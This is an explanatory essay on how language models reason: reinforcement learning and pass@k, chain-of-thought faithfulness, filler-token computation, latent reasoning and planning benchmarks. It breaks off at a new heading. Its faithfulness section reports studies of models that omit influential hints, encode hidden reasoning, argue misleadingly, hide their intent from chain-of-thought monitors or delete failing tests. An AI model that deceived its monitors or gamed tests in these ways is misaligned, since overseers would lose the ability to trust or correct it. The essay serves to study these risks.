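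The training algorithm doesn't identify which step made an attempt succeed. If a successful attempt contains a mistake that happens to cancel out, training reinforces the mistake too. Rewarding only correct answers therefore doesn't ensure that the written reasoning can be checked or that it leads to the answer, according to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

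Training on outcomes can lengthen chains of thought even if nobody rewards length. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a small model that had learned to write routes without dead ends, had it attempt new graphs, and trained it further on the attempts that reached a destination by a valid search. After four rounds, its success rate on medium-sized graphs rose from 21 to 92 per cent. Its chains also grew longer, because successful attempts often included backtracking, which the original training text lacked.

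Users don't always see these chains. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the raw chain of thought, showed a summary in ChatGPT, and charged developers for the hidden tokens as output. A developer who received a 200-token answer could therefore pay for several thousand tokens. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning in full.

### Counting the problems a model can solve

Reinforcement learning clearly raises scores on problems with checkable answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it also allows models to solve problems that were previously out of reach. Their study, a runner-up for best paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses a measure called pass@k. The model gets k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds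 independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 5 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 3.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model is almost certain to solve both at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first.

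Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images, mostly in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, the original 32-billion-weight model's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained version's. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

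With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to school-level problems that the original model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. At least one solution contained valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and for 5 of 6 hard competition problems. The results were similar in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

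"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning methods make models find solutions more efficiently but don't give them new ways to reason. Distillation, which trains a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the small model's score, however many attempts it was allowed. This makes sense because the stronger model's text can contain methods the small model would never have tried.

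The evidence that training narrows a model's range is good for the models the researchers tested. Their further claim, that the trained model's solutions were already present in the original, is harder to establish. They support it partly by showing that the original model assigned high probability to those solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. A language model also gives every possible text some probability, so "already present" has to mean "likely enough to turn up in a reasonable number of attempts". The researchers leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

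### A few hundred borrowed tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens that account for the improvement. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, and compared the original and the trained model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised the success rate per attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

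They then had the original model write the solutions, but replaced its next token with the trained model's whenever the two models' most likely tokens differed. Replacing about 4 per cent of the tokens raised the success rate to 18.4 per cent, achieving 90 per cent of the full gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised the rate to 13.2 per cent.

The later changes mattered more and were hard to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking a step, but when the researchers forced the original model to write "Wait" at preset kinds of places, its success rate dropped to 4.5 per cent. In a sample of successful solutions, most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words rather than signs of reflection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may improve the model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong.

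If reinforcement learning only made the original model more likely to produce texts to which it already assigned high probability, a sampling method that favours those texts directly should produce the same gain. One such method gave no consistent improvement on the competition problems, though it recovered about a fifth of the gain on an easier test.

The solutions in this experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent amounts to roughly 250 borrowed tokens in each. Each borrowed token also influenced everything the original model wrote after it, and the solutions became nearly twice as long as before. The experiment shows that the original model could do most of the work of solving the problems once something else had chosen these tokens, and that the ability to choose them well is a large part of what training added.

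With 256 attempts, the original and trained models again solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6 and 61.4 per cent. The two combined solved 67.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this reveals new reasoning paths, since the combination is a different system from either model.

### Problems that were out of reach

Under the advantage formula, reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success. If all four attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, as Cai and colleagues stress. They therefore gave their models a small number of worked solutions from a stronger model, for problems the models could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, then continued with reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points compared with the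 original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But learning from worked solutions is a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to extend a model's range, so this result doesn't show what rewards alone can do.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a cleaner test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial puzzle, so they knew everything in its training data. In the puzzle, certain strings of letters can be replaced by a single letter. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a", so "bae" can be reduced to "bc" and then to "a". The model had been trained only on single steps like these. It then had to reduce long strings to one letter within 256 tokens, and the harder strings needed more single steps than would fit.

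Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 new problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for instance by going directly from "bae" to "a". The reward depended on the final letter and the format, so invalid shortcuts could also have earned it, but most of the combined steps the model came to use were valid.

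The researchers compared GRPO with a simpler method that keeps the model's successful attempts and trains it to predict their tokens. With the simpler method, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid steps. That method trains the model to copy everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes, whereas GRPO also makes the model less likely to repeat steps that are common in failed attempts.

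Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on a task of simplifying logical circuits. Their results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce procedures that the original model practically never uses. But the task made this easier. The hard problems were out of reach because of the token limit, and the model already knew every rule needed for a longer solution. Also, 60 per cent of the training problems could be solved within the limit by single steps, so the model could earn rewards on those while it discovered shortcuts. Frydenlund's path-star models likewise learned a hard task only with the help of easier versions.

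### What the starting model needs

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models differed in what they could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes models by whether they can already produce complete solutions and whether they can do the individual steps. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions, training mainly makes them more frequent, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. If it can do the steps but rarely puts them together, training may teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning created new combinations of skills only in models that already had the component skills.

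Having the component skills is not enough, however. In Qu's experiments, some small models could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest amount of training on combined steps fixed this. Another remedy is to reward partial success first and require a fully correct result later. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes this as crucial for learning new procedures in its programming tasks.

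Greater reliability can also be hard to distinguish from a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by improving the parts of a task that a model can already do. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the solution in about one attempt in a thousand, and has a 22 per cent chance of completing it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, the model completes the solution in 35 per cent of attempts. It has learned no new steps, but it now often solves the problem on the first try, when before it usually failed even with hundreds of attempts.

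For someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer, that improvement matters more than whether a thousand earlier attempts would have included a correct solution. Yue and colleagues started their mathematics experiments with models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. If, as the sceptics argue, those models could already produce valid solutions to hard problems and rewards only made them do so more often, then the models had learned to work through such problems by predicting text.

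## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

When a model tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups writes "3, 4, 4, 2, 5, 5", each number carries a result into the next forward pass and shows a reader the position the model has computed. Written reasoning doesn't always do both. A model may need the extra tokens to find an answer even though the text misdescribes how it got there. It may also settle on an answer before writing a derivation, which then doesn't affect the answer.

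Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. In post-hoc rationalisation, the text justifies an answer the model had already reached. In scaffolding, the model needs the extra forward passes it gets by writing the text, but the words don't reflect what it computes in them. In steganography, the text carries information in a code, such as certain word choices, that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice.

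No single test detects all of these. To look for rationalisation, researchers plant an influence on the answer and check whether the text mentions it. Paraphrasing the text can expose a code, because accuracy should drop if the exact wording mattered. To test for scaffolding, researchers edit the text and check whether the answer changes. Suppose they change the 2 that the model wrote after the fourth swap to a 3. A model that relies on its text should then finish at cup 1 instead of cup 5. If it still finishes at 5, it got the answer in some other way. Lanham and colleagues made such edits to the reasoning of Claude models in 2023 and found that the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

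### Hints that the text leaves out

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test for rationalisation, also in 2023. According to Young, they added a bias to the prompt, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the position of the correct answers followed a pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations never mentioned it.

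*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models trained to reason at length mention the hints they use. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the same question comes with a hint that the answer is C. The hint very likely caused the switch, so faithful written reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

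Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using six types of hint and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29 per cent of those given with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged a hint that had influenced them ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Averaged across models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for sycophancy hints, which suggest an answer the model might adopt to please someone, and 35.5 per cent for consistency hints.

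These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three automatic methods of judging this to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. The choice of method is less likely to explain the large differences between models, but it could account for a difference as small as 60 versus 65 per cent.

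Other results also make it hard to give one figure for how honest reasoning models are. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful? (2025)* found that reasoning models mention influences on their answers significantly more often than models not trained to reason. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Still, the experiments show that models often leave out something that changed their answer, even when the text is long and looks careful.

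### When the text has to carry the work

A model can copy a hinted answer such as "C" from the prompt in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that complex problems, by contrast, often require a model to put its reasoning into words. Emmons and colleagues tested this on tasks that models can't do without a chain of thought. They report that, without substantial help, the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor, which is a person or program that reads the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

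Emmons and colleagues therefore propose measuring monitorability instead of faithfulness. A chain of thought is monitorable if a monitor can use it to detect the behaviour of interest, even if it is incomplete. For example, if a coding model writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, a monitor can detect this although the text omits many other influences on the model's decision.

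The limits on a single forward pass support this reply. If a model correctly tracks 600 swaps and its layers can handle only 40 at a time, something in its text must carry the ball's position forward. But newer models can do more without text. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested models without written reasoning on more than 30,000 questions and estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that each model completes half the time. The figure was over three minutes for GPT-5.5, and across models it has doubled roughly every year for the past six years. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve problems for which OpenAI's older o3-mini needs more than 1,500 reasoning tokens. A newer model may therefore not need to write out its reasoning on a problem that an older model could solve only by doing so.

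Nor does text that carries the work have to be easy to understand. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, trained Qwen3-235B with a reward that went up when its own answer was right and down when its reasoning helped another model find that answer:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − P(other model is correct, given the reasoning)

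The model learned to write the correct answer early, follow it with "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong conclusion. It still gave the correct answer at the end because it had learned to use the cue word to locate it. The other model followed the argument and got the answer wrong. This behaviour required a reward that favoured misleading text. In related experiments, the researchers tried to get the model to hide its work on one question inside its reasoning about another, but it never did and instead found easier ways to earn the reward.

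Developers may also accidentally train a model to hide its intentions. According to Baker and colleagues, a model trained heavily to avoid being flagged by a monitor can learn to keep misbehaving without stating its intention in its written reasoning.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Researchers use filler tokens to test whether a chain of thought helps because of its words or because it gives the model extra positions for computation. They replace the chain of thought with something like a row of dots, which is the same for every question and so contains no information about the answer. If the model is more accurate with the dots than when it answers immediately, the extra positions must have caused the improvement.

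Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tried this with a problem called 3SUM in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). The model reads a list of numbers and decides whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For 25, 31, 48 and 54 the answer is yes, because 25, 31 and 54 give 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 in the first digit and 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 in the second. A list of 12 numbers has 220 possible triples, which is a lot for a small network to check at once.

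The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million weights from scratch. On lists of 12 three-digit entries, it got 66 per cent right when it answered immediately, which was close to guessing, and 100 per cent with dots, even though the model without dots had trained for five times as many steps. Dots can help because each one gives the model another position at which to compute. The model can add 25 and 31 at one dot and 25 and 48 at another. In the next layer, it checks at each dot whether some third number completes the sum, and at the answer position it then checks whether there was a match at any dot.

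The model learned this method from training data in which half the examples had a chain of thought that wrote out the sum of every pair, and the other half had dots in the same places. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on dots, its accuracy on slightly longer lists was about 71 per cent, the same as without dots. It also didn't learn to use dots from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results. Ordinary explanations usually have steps like these, which may explain why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, the commercial models that others had tested, gained nothing from filler.

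### Why dots can't replace a written step

Dots let a transformer do more calculations in parallel, but they don't add serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the last. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones as the model processes the dots. If the first dot's position produces a result in layer 30, the second dot's position can use it only from layer 31 onwards. A third dot that depends on the second dot's result has to use a still later layer. In a 60-layer network, such a chain can pass through at most 60 layers, however many dots there are.

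Writing "4" for the ball's position avoids this limit because the "4" becomes input to the network's first layer. A dot also becomes input to the first layer, but it carries no result because it is the same whatever the network has computed.

Pfau and colleagues make the same point in terms of TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Adding n³ dots to a prompt of n tokens doesn't change the number of layers. The matching circuit needs more gates, but their number still grows only as a power of n, so any problem the transformer solves this way is still in TC⁰. Dots may let a transformer solve more of the problems in that class, but none outside it. A long enough chain of thought can solve problems outside TC⁰ if the usual conjectures hold.

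### Hidden arithmetic in large models

Large models now answer more accurately with filler text, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). Neither was trained by reinforcement learning to write chains of thought. The researchers put dots, counting numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer, and showed the models five worked examples in the same format. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

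| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and so on | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

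Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well in the Mozart task, but scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, because the computation at those positions can't use text that comes later. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, which is trained to reason in writing. With that reasoning suppressed, filler raised its score on the equations from 31 to 46 per cent. When the researchers told it not to reason in words and gave it examples with filler, it wrote its own filler in 71 per cent of attempts, and its score also rose.

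Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what happens at the dots. This method takes an activation vector from the middle of the network and applies the matrix that normally comes after the last layer, which shows which tokens the model would predict if the network stopped there. For tungsten and carbon, the first atomic number (74) tends to show up at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. Their sum, 80, appears in the last layers just before the answer. When the model gets the answer wrong, the two atomic numbers usually still appear but the sum does not.

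The researchers then built a procedure that recovers such values without knowing them in advance. It gives another language model the 50 tokens that stand out most across all the filler positions, and that model guesses what the first was working on. With the better of two guessing models, the procedure identified the hidden values in 82 to 94 per cent of correctly answered examples. Some of this success came from context, since element names among the 50 tokens helped to pick out the right numbers in the two-fact task. But when the researchers replaced the true values in the list with random ones, success fell from 82 to 39 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 90 to 28 per cent for Kimi K2, so the second model was not just guessing plausible numbers.

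The model may not use a value that researchers can read from its hidden states, so the researchers also tested whether swapping these values changed the answer. They took two questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the keys and values stored at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among all possible tokens, and the model switched to it in 13 per cent of cases. The hidden values therefore affect the answer, although the model can also draw on the question itself.

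The logit lens can mislead, particularly in early layers, so Brauer and colleagues checked it against the Jacobian lens, a tool from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The Jacobian lens located the same values in the same places, with accuracy within 2 percentage points. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the contents a model could put into words form a shared workspace inside it, which would help explain why hidden steps decode to tokens like "74" or "tungsten". But because both lenses translate activations into vocabulary, either could miss an intention to deceive, which has no single token.

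Baherwani and colleagues tested more models but recovered less of what they compute. They gave 13 models nested arithmetic problems and multiplications of two four-digit numbers, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler between the question and the answer. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on arithmetic and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on multiplication. Nine of the models did at least slightly better on multiplication with filler, while GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did 2 to 3 points worse. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its reply themselves and warn that this may have skewed the result. Their probes on Qwen3-235B could predict the final answer from the filler positions, but this doesn't reveal the steps the model took to reach it.

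Their other tests suggest that some of the gains don't come from hidden reasoning about the question. On multiplication without worked examples, filler still improved Qwen3-235B's results when the researchers blocked the filler positions from accessing any earlier text. Those positions had no information about the problem, so the filler must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. Brauer's transplants are better evidence of hidden computation because they moved information about a particular question.

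Baherwani and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second instruction, to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5 per cent of odd products without filler and 44.5 per cent with filler, while its accuracy on the other products stayed the same. Filler made no significant difference on two harder rules. The model was openly told to follow the rule, so doing so involved no deception. The experiment shows only that a model can do a small amount of extra work that leaves no trace in the text.

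### Vectors and loops instead of words

Some designs let the network feed more than a token back to its first layer. In Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the final activation vector at one position becomes the input at the next, with no word chosen in between. In a looped transformer, the vectors at all positions go through the same layers again:

hᵏ⁺¹ = TF(hᵏ)

where h⁰ is the list of token embeddings, TF is the block of layers, and k counts the rounds. Both designs add serial computation, because results from the top layer return to the bottom.

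*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares reasoning in written steps with reasoning in vectors or loops. To add eight numbers in pairs, a written chain of thought can do the seven additions one after another. A looped network that is wide enough can do them in three rounds, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. More generally, the paper shows that it is enough for the number of written steps to grow in proportion to the total number of operations, while the number of rounds with vectors or loops need only grow in proportion to the longest chain of operations that depend on one another.

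The forms also differ in which problems they can solve. TCᵏ is the class of problems solvable by circuits like those in TC⁰, but with depth that can grow as fast as (log n)ᵏ. With about (log n)ᵏ rounds, a model using loops or continuous vectors can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, whereas a model using the same number of written tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. This assumes that the network can be wider for longer inputs and that each input length can have its own network.

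Written reasoning has an advantage on problems where randomness helps. Because software can pick each token at random, a model can use many random samples to estimate, for example, how many solutions a puzzle has when there are too many to list. Xu and Sato prove that this lets a model approximately solve some counting problems that vector and loop methods without randomness cannot.

A third approach keeps tokens but removes their ordinary meaning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained it to reason in sequences such as "C AE F A BB D". They first gave the model a worded solution followed by these tokens, but let it use only the question and the new tokens when producing its answer, so any help from the solution had to pass through the new tokens. They later removed the worded solution and continued training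 with reinforcement learning. The model used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens and did about as well as with ordinary chains of thought. By contrast, Ramji and colleagues say that methods based on continuous vectors have so far done worse than worded reasoning, despite their theoretical advantages.

| Form of reasoning | What returns to the first layer | Adds serial steps? | Can a person read it? |
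|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | The same symbols for every question | No | No |
| Words | The chosen token | Yes | Usually |
| New tokens without ordinary meaning | The chosen token | Yes | No |
| Continuous vectors | The final vector at the last position | Yes | No |
| Repeated layers | The vectors at all positions | Yes | No |

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, as Davies and Bearman report. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, for example when instructed to. Press reports claim that Astra uses a looped transformer, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Several safety experts who spoke to Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other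 companies going further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

### What a reader can infer

A reader can check the steps of a chain of thought without knowing whether they caused the answer. If the text contains a valid proof, the theorem is true, even if the model guessed the result first and found the proof later. A reader can check a calculation or a quotation the same way. But checking the steps doesn't show why the model chose this argument over another, or what it would do with a slightly different question.

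If the written reasoning mentions a shortcut, that is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of a mention is weaker evidence that the model didn't take one. Suppose a user's stated opinion sways 30 per cent of a model's answers. The reasoning mentions the opinion in 54 per cent of those cases, about the average Young found for sycophancy hints, and never mentions it when it had no effect. Out of 1,000 answers, the opinion sways 300, and the reasoning leaves it out in 138 of them. It also leaves it out in the 700 answers that the opinion didn't sway. So if the reasoning doesn't mention the opinion, the chance that the opinion swayed the answer is 138 in 838, or about 16 per cent, roughly half the 30 per cent chance before reading it.

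Users often can't read the full reasoning text. *Beyond Training (2026)* records that in May 2026, OpenAI gave developers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. The difference may also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

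Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer is not a reliable way to find out. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So (2026)*, researchers inserted their own sentences into models' reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models seldom mentioned them when explaining those answers. Qwen3-235B disclosed extreme insertions only 17.9 per cent of the time. A user who suspects that her own opinion swayed the answer will learn more by deleting it from the question and asking again in a new conversation. It is better to repeat this several times, since answers also vary by chance.

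## How well do models reason and plan when tested?

Between 2022 and 2025, sceptics found that models failed when a problem was reworded without changing its logic, or when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text. Models that could only reproduce familiar patterns of text should fail in these ways. They should also get nowhere with problems that nobody has solved, but in 2026 models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

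### Blocks under other names

In Blocksworld, a player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. If C sits on A and the goal is to have A on B, the player must first move C elsewhere. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues turned such problems into a benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), and found GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions and change. The problems were fairly simple, since according to the group's *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they involve at most five blocks and most can be solved in eight steps or fewer. People also make mistakes on them, with a preliminary score of 70 per cent for finding the shortest plan.

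In the renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block might become "attacking" an object. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best model without special training in reasoning, solved 62.6 per cent of the ordinary problems. No model without such training solved as many as 5 per cent of the renamed ones.

OpenAI's o1 solved 247 of 600 renamed problems when the prompt included a worked example. It solved 224 when random strings replaced the words and the prompt had no example. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in both versions. It took about a quarter of a second per problem, compared with 82 and 111 seconds for o1.

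The drop after renaming shows that the models relied on familiar words, which a planner doesn't need. But o1's 224 correct plans are hard to explain as recall, because no earlier texts used the random strings. Guessing doesn't explain them either, because three possible moves at each of six steps already give 729 sequences, few of which reach the goal. So o1 could plan to some extent, but much less reliably than a program that ignores the names.

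### When the right answer is unlikely text

Ciphers allow a cleaner test of the same weakness because decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. The cipher rot-13, for example, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "from" becomes "sebz". In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the message was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable.

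A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model reads "sbez" imperfectly, and the letters alone make "form" 20 times as likely as "from". If both words fit the sentence equally well, "form" gets a probability of 20/21, or 95 per cent. But after "The letter came", the context alone might make "from" 100 times as likely as "form". The combined odds of "form" to "from" are then 20 to 100, so "form", the correct reading, gets a probability of only 17 per cent.

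This is good evidence that GPT-4 didn't decode the way a program does, since a program would ignore how plausible the message is. GPT-4 may still have had some procedure, because it decoded some improbable sentences, which are hard to guess. McCoy and colleagues similarly write that once we recognise that these models are statistical next-word predictors, it becomes "remarkable" that they can do rot-13 at all.

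### Puzzles that only get bigger

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, kept the wording of a puzzle fixed and increased its size. The researchers, who worked at Apple, compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode with counterparts that don't write long chains of thought. They took 25 samples per model at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and had a simulator check every move. They used four puzzles:

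- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
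- Blocks World is the block-stacking puzzle again, with more blocks.

On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities and may face "fundamental barriers".

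### How long the answer gets

To judge that conclusion, it helps to work out how much a model has to write. To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table assumes 10 tokens per move, an estimate from Lawsen's (2025) reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The last column shows how often a model would get the whole answer right if it had a 1 per cent chance of error on each move and never corrected a mistake.

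| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

An answer for 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens, so no model could have passed at that size. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, also points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original study counted those cases as failures. Some models' answers stopped partway through a long list of moves, with a note that the rest was omitted to keep the answer short.

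Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Most of the programs were correct and took under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. The correct programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they can plan, because the standard solution appears in many textbooks.

### What survives the replies

Shojaee and colleagues revised their study in response. They removed the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the River Crossing results from six pairs upwards. They also showed that output limits can't explain the remaining failures. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes only a few thousand tokens, which Lawsen concedes is well below the limit. He suggests that the models stopped before reaching it. But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list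 of moves, and the simulator typically found a wrong move after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves needed for eight disks.

Compounding errors explain more of the collapse. In the table, a model with a constant error rate goes from mostly succeeding to almost always failing when a few disks are added. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether unlucky random draws were responsible by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick the token it ranked most likely. The model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, so unlucky draws weren't the main cause. But a model can also make mistakes by ranking a wrong move first.

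Two findings don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. It was nearly perfect on the 31 moves for five disks, yet it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, making its first mistake as early as the fourth. This puzzle is solvable and its answer is short, so neither of Lawsen's main objections applies. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing puzzles of this size in training. If so, this is the same dependence on familiar material seen in the renamed Blocksworld problems.

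The researchers also put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, and the models did no better. This result and Lawsen's programs suggest that the models had trouble carrying out the method hundreds of times, rather than finding it. A similar test with Checker Jumping is less informative because the method in the prompt was trial and error with backtracking, which can take many more steps than the solution itself.

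The tests provide solid evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures and at some short but unfamiliar puzzles. They don't establish a fundamental limit, because all the models came from one period and the researchers didn't let them run code.

### Games without instructions

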